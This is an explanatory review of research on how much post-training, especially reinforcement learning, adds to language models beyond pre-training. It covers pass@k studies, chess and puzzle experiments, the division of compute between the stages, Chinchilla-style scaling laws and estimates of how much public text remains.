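These results show that a few examples are not enough for every task. They don't show where the ability came from, because Raghavendra and colleagues did not give the base model many attempts at each problem. A model that improves from 15% to 47% may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes.

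In Interconnects, Lambert rejects the word "superficial" but keeps much of the hypothesis, comparing a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of a season. The team then spends the year improving aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more during the season than from one chassis to the next. Lambert's group raised the average score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 while leaving most of pre-training unchanged. However, Lambert counts mid-training as part of post-training, so some of this gain may come from mid-training.

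Lambert's main evidence is how few prompts reinforcement learning needs. Developers had tried to teach models mathematics with up to 14.3 million worked examples, but a few thousand reinforcement-learning prompts later produced better results. Lambert infers that the ability was latent in the base model. However, training on even a small set of prompts can involve millions of rollouts, as it did for R1-Zero. Lambert also concedes that it is hard to tell whether a skill is entirely new.

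Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to make the hypothesis precise. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program may use a model's weights without counting their length, and may contain a prompt, fine-tuning data or a set of changes to the weights. The information a model contains about the task is then:

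information = (shortest program without the model) − (shortest program with the model)

On this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without a pre-trained model but only a short program with one. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the team looked for short ones that worked. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong results from models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Pre-trained checkpoints could already perform strongly, but typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. After post-training, far shorter programs gave the same performance.

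So pre-training made the performance reachable, and post-training made it much easier to reach. But the measure leaves out the work of finding the program. The combination to a safe is only a few digits long, but it can take a long time to discover. For the same reason, small updates are weak evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing. Morris and colleagues, who trained only 13 numbers, report that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reproduces the accuracy of four reinforcement-trained models by training a small add-on to imitate each of them on 100 problems, but reinforcement learning had already found the changes that the add-ons copied.

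### Giving the base model more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most influential evidence that post-training brings out existing ability. It compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

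In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself.

Lucky guesses do not explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 GSM8K problems it solved least often, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with correct reasoning. Code, which has to pass tests, showed the same pattern as mathematics.

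Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They found that a short run of reinforcement learning mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as step breaks and answer markers. When they strengthened those features directly in the model from before reinforcement learning, they recovered about 80% of the gain.

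Most of that gain came from presenting answers in a form the grader could process. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%. They then examined 29 GSM8K problems that a related model got right only after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct.

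### Longer training and unfamiliar puzzles

Yue and colleagues tested fairly short training runs, which left open whether much more training would change the result. ProRL, an Nvidia project, ran reinforcement learning for much longer on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its developers reported that the trained model could solve some logic puzzles that the starting model could not. Nvidia still describes ProRL as having expanded what the model could reason about, but says progress eventually plateaued.

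Wu and colleagues, who include some of ProRL's developers, later gave its models 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question on most tests. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. If these differences were due to chance alone, the two numbers would be about equal, so the model seems to have lost more solvable questions through training than it gained.

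The results varied a great deal between puzzles:

| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | Both 100% at 2,048 |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | Starting model 40%, ProRL 30% at 1,024 |

On three other puzzles, including a version of graph colouring with 20 points, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. Longer training can evidently expand what a model can solve, but it did so for only a few kinds of problem.

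The best evidence that post-training adds ability comes from puzzles that the starting model could not solve at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the game, so the model could not have seen the solutions in pre-training. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles of one type. Having no successes in 12,800 attempts puts its average success rate below about one in 4,000.

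Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve the model, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Performance improved at first but soon levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. After this warm-up, they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly, ending at 100%.

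By any practical threshold, this is new ability, and it came without worked solutions to copy. It also counts as a gain from good post-training data, because the difference came from a grader that gave credit for partial progress. In a separate set of programming tasks about bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of what they had learned, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

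### Tasks with many steps

Reinforcement learning may add more on agent tasks than on problems that call for a single answer. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the reinforcement-trained model solved five that the starting model never solved, and failed one that the starting model had solved. SFT on the same 200 training problems produced a model that solved three new questions but failed seven that the starting model had solved.

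Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do, but the difference is very small, a gain of five problems against a loss of one. On mathematics problems, which they included as a control and did not train on, the reinforcement-trained model gained three and lost three, so the main result is not far from the level of noise.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect from this training on four agent benchmarks, including database queries and tool use. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, unlike those Yue and colleagues tested on single answers. Their lead shrank, and they sometimes fell behind, when the models could take only a few turns.

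To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning in the same situation and compared their next actions. On a coding task, the trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations, but just after a mistake it did so in 67.3%. When both versions continued from the same mistake, the trained version finished successfully in 38.5% of cases and the starting version in 22.9%. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at recovering from mistakes but had not improved its typical step.

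Recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes a mistake at 10% of steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the attempt. Training leaves that rate unchanged but teaches the model to correct nine out of ten mistakes.

| Length of task | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 0.5% | 61% |
| 200 steps | 1 in 1.4 billion | 13% |

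On a 50-step task, the model would usually succeed within a few hundred attempts even before post-training, so the improvement from post-training would count as elicitation under pass@k. On a 200-step task, no realistic number of attempts would be enough, and the same improvement would count as new ability. For software-engineering tasks that take hundreds of turns, there may be little difference between reliability and ability.

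### When earlier post-training supplied the ability

Many of these experiments started from a model that had already been post-trained rather than from a base model. ProRL used one that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1, and Sun and colleagues used one that Alibaba had post-trained. Even if reinforcement learning only brings out what such a model can already do, the ability may have come from the earlier post-training data rather than from the pre-training corpus.

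*Select and Improve* (2026) shows how this can happen, using artificial mathematics problems that a model can solve by working either forwards or backwards. Models fine-tuned on only one strategy improved with reinforcement learning and carried their skill over to longer problems, but then levelled off at about 50% to 60%. A model fine-tuned on both strategies picked between them at random at first. With reinforcement learning, it learned which to use for each type of problem and did better. Both strategies came from the fine-tuning data, so reinforcement learning had not added a new one.

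SFT on a stronger model's solutions can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, unlike the reinforcement-trained version. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to just 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

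A June 2026 experiment by Hugh Zhang is harder to classify. Zhang used SFT and reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights. The model reached 24% on GSM8K, matching a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 12 billion weights. This is surprising for such an old model. According to RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, multiple sources suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with models from about 2024 onwards. Wu and colleagues name GPT-2 as a model in which reinforcement learning alone seems unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning.

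Zhang's result doesn't contradict them, because GPT-2 first had SFT on solutions that a newer model wrote. The comparison with GPT-3 therefore varies both the size of the pre-trained model and the quality of the post-training data, since no model of GPT-3's generation could have written comparable solutions.

The experiment shows that, on one narrow kind of problem, good post-training data can make up for at least an eightfold difference in model size. It doesn't establish whether GPT-2 had this ability all along or reinforcement learning created it. Testing GPT-2 with many attempts per problem before SFT, after SFT and after reinforcement learning would distinguish between the two. Pre-training still made a large difference to the final score, since Llama 3 8B reached 46.5% after SFT on just 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning.

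### An ability that appears once in 10,000 attempts

An ability that appears once in 10,000 attempts has no practical value to a user. At $0.10 to $1 per attempt, one success would cost $1,000 to $10,000 on average, and the user would need a reliable way to pick it out from thousands of failures. If training raises the success rate to 50%, two attempts are usually enough. The product has then gained a usable ability it did not have before, even if the change counts as elicitation under pass@k.

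Such a rare ability is also hard to train. In 256 attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one success is only 2.5%, so ordinary reinforcement learning would almost always have nothing to reinforce. The developer has to help, such as by providing a few worked solutions, partial credit or easier versions of the task. This kind of elicitation depends heavily on carefully built data, which counts in favour of the claim even if the ability first came from pre-training.

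Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues give a theoretical example of a method that is present in the training data but that pre-training alone would not make usable in practice. The task is to say whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and only a few of the training examples work through the string step by step. A model trained only to predict the next token would need extreme resources to learn the task, but reinforcement learning after that stage makes it learnable.

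The distinction matters more to a lab deciding what to train next. If reinforcement learning can only raise pass@1 to what the starting model achieves in many attempts, the gains will stop there. In 2025, Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and every trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A lab with that much room can keep improving its post-training. As the gap closes, it will need a stronger base model, a better teacher or tasks that reward partial progress.

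The questions that a model can no longer answer after post-training matter mainly to people who can run thousands of attempts and check every result, for instance when searching for a proof. For them, the base model may sometimes be better.

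## How the return on post-training depends on pre-training

Researchers can measure how much a better base model adds to post-training by training many small models from scratch and varying the two stages separately. Comparisons of released models do not isolate this effect, because labs usually change both stages at once. In the experiments so far, better pre-training raised the score a model reached after reinforcement learning, and usually made the reinforcement learning itself more productive.

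### A chess version of the training pipeline

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess, where a program can check every answer and a full training pipeline is cheap enough to run many times. They trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion weights in three stages:

1. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, on up to 52 billion tokens.
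2. In SFT, it learned from 33,000 puzzles whose answers began with written-out working, a list of several possible lines of play.
3. In reinforcement learning, it made groups of eight attempts at puzzles from a set of about 62,000, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise.

They also removed every game that passed through a position from a post-training or test puzzle. Nobody can clean a web corpus that thoroughly.

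The main analysis covers 36 training runs at four model sizes, tested on 554 puzzles of medium difficulty. Models with lower pre-training loss almost always scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at the largest. Models pre-trained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning, while those with very little pre-training gained little from it.

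On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened a correct move that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. This helps explain why reinforcement learning did more for pass@1, while pass@16 depended more on pre-training.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found a similar dependence in general-purpose language models trained to play chess with reinforcement learning. Although the reward graded the quality of each move, every model levelled off far below expert play. Using further tests, the paper traced this limit to the models' poor understanding of chess after pre-training.

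Pre-training also has diminishing returns. In *Chess SFT Models*, Shen, Li and colleagues list scores after SFT for their model with 680 million weights. On one of their two measures, it scored 0.8% with 80 million pre-training tokens, 18.1% with 640 million, 36.7% with 6.4 billion and 43.4% with 48 billion.

### One formula for both stages

Shen and colleagues combine the two stages in one formula for pass@1:

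score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

Here L is the pre-training loss, N the number of weights, T the number of pre-training tokens and C the reinforcement-learning compute in FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score that a model with loss L reaches after 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The slope, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute. Their fit for the first term is:

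f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L)

Better pre-training therefore raises both f and g, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit for a joint gain between pre-training and post-training. In the checks, ten times as many pre-training tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times as many weights raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The first term also has a ceiling. Shen and colleagues estimate that no amount of training can bring the loss in chess below about 0.412. At that loss, f is 68%.

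### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a lab has 10²⁰ FLOP to train a chess model with 680 million weights. The table is based on 6 FLOP per weight per token for pre-training and 10 for reinforcement learning. It uses the fitted f, but the losses and the slope of 0.05 are invented. It leaves out the small amount of compute used for SFT.

| Share for reinforcement learning | Pre-training tokens | Rollout tokens | Loss | f(L) | Second term | Predicted score |
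|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.3 billion | 0.7 billion | 0.466 | 35.7% | −6.5 points | 29.2% |
| 28% | 17.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 0.470 | 34.1% | −2.8 points | 31.3% |
| 60% | 9.8 billion | 8.8 billion | 0.481 | 30.0% | −1.1 points | 28.9% |

In the middle row, reinforcement learning gets 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, whose logarithm is 19.45, so the second term is 0.05 × (19.45 − 20), or about −0.028. Using only 5% of the compute for reinforcement learning gives a slightly better base model but too little practice on puzzles, while using 60% gives plenty of practice to a weaker base model.

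Shen and colleagues searched about 400 ways to split the budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning for each combination of model size and budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. The score changes little near the best split, so the exact percentages matter less than the upward trend. As the budget grows, extra pre-training improves the score less, while the slope for reinforcement learning gets steeper.

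At the best split, one more FLOP adds the same amount to the score in either stage. This gives a simple rule:

RL compute / pre-training compute = (gain from 10 times the RL compute) / (gain from 10 times the pre-training compute)

With a best share of 28% for reinforcement learning, and at the local rates of gain at that split, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning produced about 39% as much gain as a tenfold increase in pre-training (0.28 / 0.72). But when reinforcement learning gets less than its best share, an extra FLOP spent on it adds more than an extra FLOP of pre-training. If the chess result carried over to language, DeepSeek's R1-Zero would be well below the best share, because its reinforcement learning used at most about 5% as much compute as its pre-training.

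### Why the chess split does not give one for frontier models

The largest budget in the search was 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-4's pre-training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20,000 times as much. The best share rose by 8 points between 50 million and 680 million weights, an increase that takes roughly 200 times the compute at about 20 tokens per weight. A straight line through those two points reaches just under 50% at GPT-4's scale, but there is no evidence that the trend is straight or that it continues that far.

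The formula was already less accurate at the top of the tested range. When Shen and colleagues used results from smaller models to predict those for the 680-million-weight models, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points when they left out any other size. That error is larger than any difference between the splits in the table.

The formula also adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but real gains level off. Only the runs with 20 million weights went on long enough to show where they do. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pre-training loss.

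Language differs from chess in ways that would change the best split. The chess models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens and needed no knowledge of the world. Doubling the number of tokens also cut the part of their loss that comes from limited data by about 38%, compared with about 18% in a standard estimate for language.

Every model was trained on the same SFT examples and the same pool of puzzles, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for the claim about post-training *data*. The formula compares reinforcement-learning compute with pre-training, so it does not show how much a better set of puzzles would have helped.

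Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with text. They pre-trained a language model with 1 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and ran SFT and reinforcement learning on 14 versions saved during pre-training. Lower loss again predicted higher final scores, and more pre-training tokens again made reinforcement learning more productive. The test used only one model size, so it supports the general pattern but not the 20% to 28% split.

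### More text or more relevant text

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models for *EvoLM*, most with 1 billion or 4 billion weights. They varied four stages of training: pre-training on general web text, continued pre-training on mathematical text, SFT and reinforcement learning.

The smaller model soon gained little from extra general text. Its accuracy on mathematics after SFT, measured by the majority answer of 16 attempts, rose from 8% to 15% when pre-training increased from 20 billion to 80 billion tokens, but reached only 17% at 320 billion. Reinforcement learning added to the score throughout, but it too gained almost nothing from pre-training beyond 80 billion tokens. Some scores on tasks outside mathematics fell after 160 billion tokens.

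The larger model could use more text. These are the scores on mathematics after both SFT and reinforcement learning, with one attempt per problem:

| General pre-training tokens | 1 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| 160 billion | 17.5% | 27.8% |

The second 80 billion tokens improved the larger model's score by 12 points, but a developer who tested only the smaller model would have concluded that they were useless.

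Mathematical text helped much more than general text. After pre-training on 160 billion tokens of general text and then SFT, the smaller model scored 6.0% on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected set of school word problems. It scored 21.0% when it was pre-trained on another 50 billion tokens, 42 billion of them mathematical, before the same SFT. The score was slightly lower, at 19.3%, when all 50 billion were mathematical, probably because the model forgot some of its general training.

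Reinforcement learning also depended on this stage. Without the mathematical text, it sometimes left the model worse than SFT alone, and its benefit tended to grow as Qi and colleagues added more of the text. The models were weak even after all four stages, and Qi and colleagues used only one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. Still, the result fits the chess experiments. In both, reinforcement learning helped when earlier training had prepared the model for the task.

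### What reinforcement learning needs from earlier training

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used artificial word problems to test how much preparation is enough. Each problem is a chain of arithmetic operations told as a story, for instance about animals in a zoo. They could therefore set the difficulty exactly and keep the data for different stages separate. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

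In one study, researchers pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of the same length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the problems used for reinforcement learning had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. This may explain why studies of mathematics and code, which web corpora cover heavily, have found less new ability than studies of invented puzzles.

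In another experiment, they set the problems in a different kind of story and varied how many examples of it the model saw in pre-training, all with only two operations each. When these examples made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. At 1%, or about 100 million tokens, the skills carried over even to problems with 20 operations, and reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 60%.

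Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested mid-training, which here meant ordinary next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. To compare its cost with that of reinforcement learning, they convert rollouts into an equivalent number of training tokens:

equivalent tokens = (5/3) × problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt

The factor of 5/3 is the ratio of 10 FLOP to 6 FLOP. Six attempts at one problem, each 2,048 tokens long, therefore use as much compute as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

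The best way to divide a fixed budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on how hard the problems were. For problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split worked better. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems. The best split may depend on both the model and the kind of task.

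### Reasoning data in the pre-training corpus

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia moved reasoning data even earlier, into pre-training. They pre-trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on a general corpus, while questions with worked answers made up 20% of the text for the others. The team then put models through SFT and reinforcement learning.

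| Average score | No added reasoning data in pre-training | Broad mix of reasoning data in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 52.7% | 64.1% |
| After SFT | 29.9% | 51.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.9% | 56.7% |

The tests changed from stage to stage, so only scores within a row are comparable. After reinforcement learning, the gap averaged nearly 19 points. On AIME 2024, the two models scored 12.3% and 45.2%.

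Doubling the SFT data for the model pre-trained without reasoning data brought its average to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the weakest model pre-trained with such data. But the other models had already been trained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data before SFT, probably far more than the doubled SFT set contained. The experiment therefore shows that early exposure was valuable, but not that the same number of tokens would have helped less later in training.

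Different kinds of data worked best at different stages. Pre-training on a broad collection of mixed quality gave an average score of 64.1%, compared with 55.0% for a smaller, more carefully built set. In SFT, the carefully built set did better, at 45.0% compared with 31.5%. Doubling the amount of mixed-quality SFT data lowered mathematics scores by about 5 points.

Some of the benefit of early data also appeared only after post-training. Adding the careful set to the broad collection did not change the average score after pre-training, but raised it by 4 points after SFT. Javanmard and colleagues similarly find, in a simplified mathematical model, that balanced pre-training data can create abilities that show up only after post-training. A lab that judged its corpus only by the base model's scores would miss these gains.

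### The best score for a given amount of pre-training

Controlled experiments use small models, so it helps to check their main result against released models, which are far more numerous. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask what score a developer can expect after post-training a model that was pre-trained with a given amount of compute. They use about 5,000 existing and about 2,000 new evaluations of open-weight models.

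For each benchmark, they estimate the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. This boundary follows an S-shaped curve:

best score = lowest score + range / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ of pre-training FLOP)))

At 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training compute, the best post-trained scores are 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 54% on the hardest MATH problems, 56% on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and 42% on GPQA. The best post-trained scores rose steadily with pre-training compute, but base models' scores often did not. A base model's test scores can therefore understate how well it will do after post-training.

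Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested whether an upper boundary on scores at a given amount of pre-training, estimated from one period's models, still held for later ones. Between mid-2022 and March 2025, it held on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of models that stayed below it was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On MATH, the boundary kept moving up, and on IFEval it moved somewhat at first. For most tasks, then, newer training recipes had not clearly raised the best score achievable with the same amount of pre-training.

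This is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, models write out answers only for MATH and IFEval. The four stable benchmarks are scored by the probabilities a model assigns to a list of possible answers, so a model trained to reason at length cannot use that skill on them. Reasoning at length is probably part of why o1 did so much better than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond.

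For a model with 13 billion weights, the estimated boundary on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the period to 94% at the end, which included models released up to March 2026. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Post-training does not account for all of these gains, because the estimates hold the number of weights fixed but not the pre-training compute. Pre-training 13 billion weights takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP on 1 trillion tokens and 18 times as much on 18 trillion, the number Alibaba used for Qwen2.5.

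When the researchers held compute fixed instead, the MATH boundary rose mainly for models with a lot of pre-training and hardly at all for small ones. This is consistent with better post-training helping stronger base models more, as in chess. But developers with more compute may also have better post-training data and staff, and this kind of comparison cannot separate the effects of those advantages.

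### Which side mid-training counts for

The studies draw the line between the stages in different places:

| Study | Treatment of data near the boundary |
|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, text experiment | Mathematical web text and another project's mid-training mixture both count as pre-training |
| Qi and colleagues | Mathematical text after general pre-training is a separate stage, continued pre-training |
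| Zhang, Neubig and Yue | Harder problems between pre-training and reinforcement learning are a separate stage, mid-training |
| Akter and colleagues | Questions with worked answers count as pre-training or SFT data, depending on when the model sees them |
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | Training before the base model counts as pre-training, and later adaptation to a subject counts as post-training |

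Whether a gain is credited to pre-training or post-training can depend on how continued pre-training is classified. In the EvoLM experiment, continued pre-training on 50 billion extra tokens raised the score on word problems from 6% to 21%. Those 15 points are evidence for a larger and better-chosen corpus if continued pre-training counts as pre-training, but for post-training if it counts as post-training, as it does for Lambert.

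If mid-training counted as post-training, the results on artificial word problems would no longer compare pre-training with post-training. The 10.8% advantage would come from using two post-training methods instead of one. The best split in chess would not change, since those models had no mid-training, but a language model's split would. If a lab spent 72% of its compute on pre-training and a tenth of that was mid-training, reclassifying the mid-training would raise post-training's share from 28% to about 35%.

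Nvidia's result is the hardest to attribute to either pre-training or post-training. The carefully built set in that experiment was OpenThoughts, a collection of 1.2 million SFT examples. The 19-point gap is a gain from pre-training in terms of timing, but much of it comes from the kind of purpose-built examples people usually mean when they praise post-training. A larger corpus clearly did not cause the gap, because every model was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

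The result therefore supports the claim that better corpora matter more than larger ones and counts against the claim that post-training matters more than pre-training. Anyone studying these gains should classify data by its content and how people made it when asking which data was valuable, and should separate next-token prediction from reinforcement learning when comparing methods, whatever the lab calls the stage.

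## Whether larger pre-training corpora have stopped paying

A lab can improve pre-training by using more text, by using better text, or by spending more compute on the text it has, for instance by training a bigger network. The claim that larger corpora no longer improve models concerns only the amount of text, but people often support it with evidence about all three. New models usually have more weights, more tokens and a new data filter at once, so separating the effects of these changes takes controlled experiments rather than comparisons of released models.

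### What doubling the text buys

In 2022, most of the largest language models had seen about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind to find a better balance. They fitted the final loss L to the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

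E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from a network that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute, a lab that uses more weights has to train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per weight.

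DeepMind tested a smaller model trained on more text. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while the earlier Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same compute. Both drew on the same collection of text in slightly different proportions. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. This is unusually clean evidence that more text can improve a model.

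The original constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For Chinchilla itself, this gives 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974. Doubling the text to 2.8 trillion tokens multiplies the last term by 2^−0.3658, or 0.776, and lowers the loss to 1.957. Perplexity falls from 7.20 to 7.08. The same calculation for larger corpora, with the network kept at 70 billion weights, gives:

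| Training tokens | Loss | Saved by doubling the tokens | Saved by doubling the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 14 trillion | 1.931 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| 300 trillion | 1.909 | 0.002 | 0.017 |

Doubling either the network's size or the amount of training text also doubles the training compute. At 20 tokens per weight, both lower the loss by the same amount, but at 200, doubling the network lowers it more than twice as much. Going from 14 trillion tokens to an unlimited supply of similar text would lower the loss by only 0.032, about as much as making the network four times larger.

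The 2022 law predicts only a small gain from adding text alone when a network has already seen a great deal of it, so a small gain is not a sign that pre-training has stopped working. The exact reductions in loss are uncertain, since the original experiments stopped at about 16 billion weights and 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates. With Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants, the first doubling would reduce loss by 0.025 rather than 0.017.

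### Why labs use far more text than the law calls for

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per weight is optimal only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. Labs also pay to run the model after training, and smaller models cost less to run, so labs deliberately "overtrain" small models by using more tokens per weight. The Qwen model that s1 started from was trained on about 560 tokens per weight.

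Suppose a lab wants to match Chinchilla's loss by training a smaller model on 600 tokens per weight. By the corrected formula, it needs about 21 billion weights and 12.8 trillion tokens. Training takes 2.8 times as much compute as Chinchilla's did, an extra 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, so the smaller model uses 43 billion FLOP per token, compared with Chinchilla's 140 billion. These savings equal the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use. With 100 million users and 1,000 tokens per user per day (invented figures), that takes under four months.

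The corpus in this example is nine times larger, but the loss is the same. Part of the growth in training corpora has therefore made models cheaper rather than more capable, and benchmark scores would not show that benefit.

Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for overtraining, because rollouts are also inference. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text, partly so that rollouts take less compute. If they are right, the growth of post-training has made large corpora more valuable.

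### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate starts from Google's index, which the paper puts at about 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion.

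Villalobos and colleagues judge that a lab can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting the model much, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They then multiply this by up to five to get the effective stock, because a model can learn from the same text more than once.

They expected labs to exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. With compute-optimal training, it would be enough for runs of up to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest publicly estimated pre-training run as of 2025. With 100-fold overtraining, it would have run out in 2025. Labs overtrain to save on inference, so how soon text becomes scarce depends heavily on how much they want to save.

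The same team had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then showed that well-filtered web pages could be better training data than books and papers, and that repeating text did little harm. These methods enlarged the stock of usable text, so the team pushed its predicted date later.

The shortage is already clear for some kinds of text. *InfoLaw* (2026) built its corpus from 15 trillion English tokens in Common Crawl, a free web archive, and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-duplicates. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

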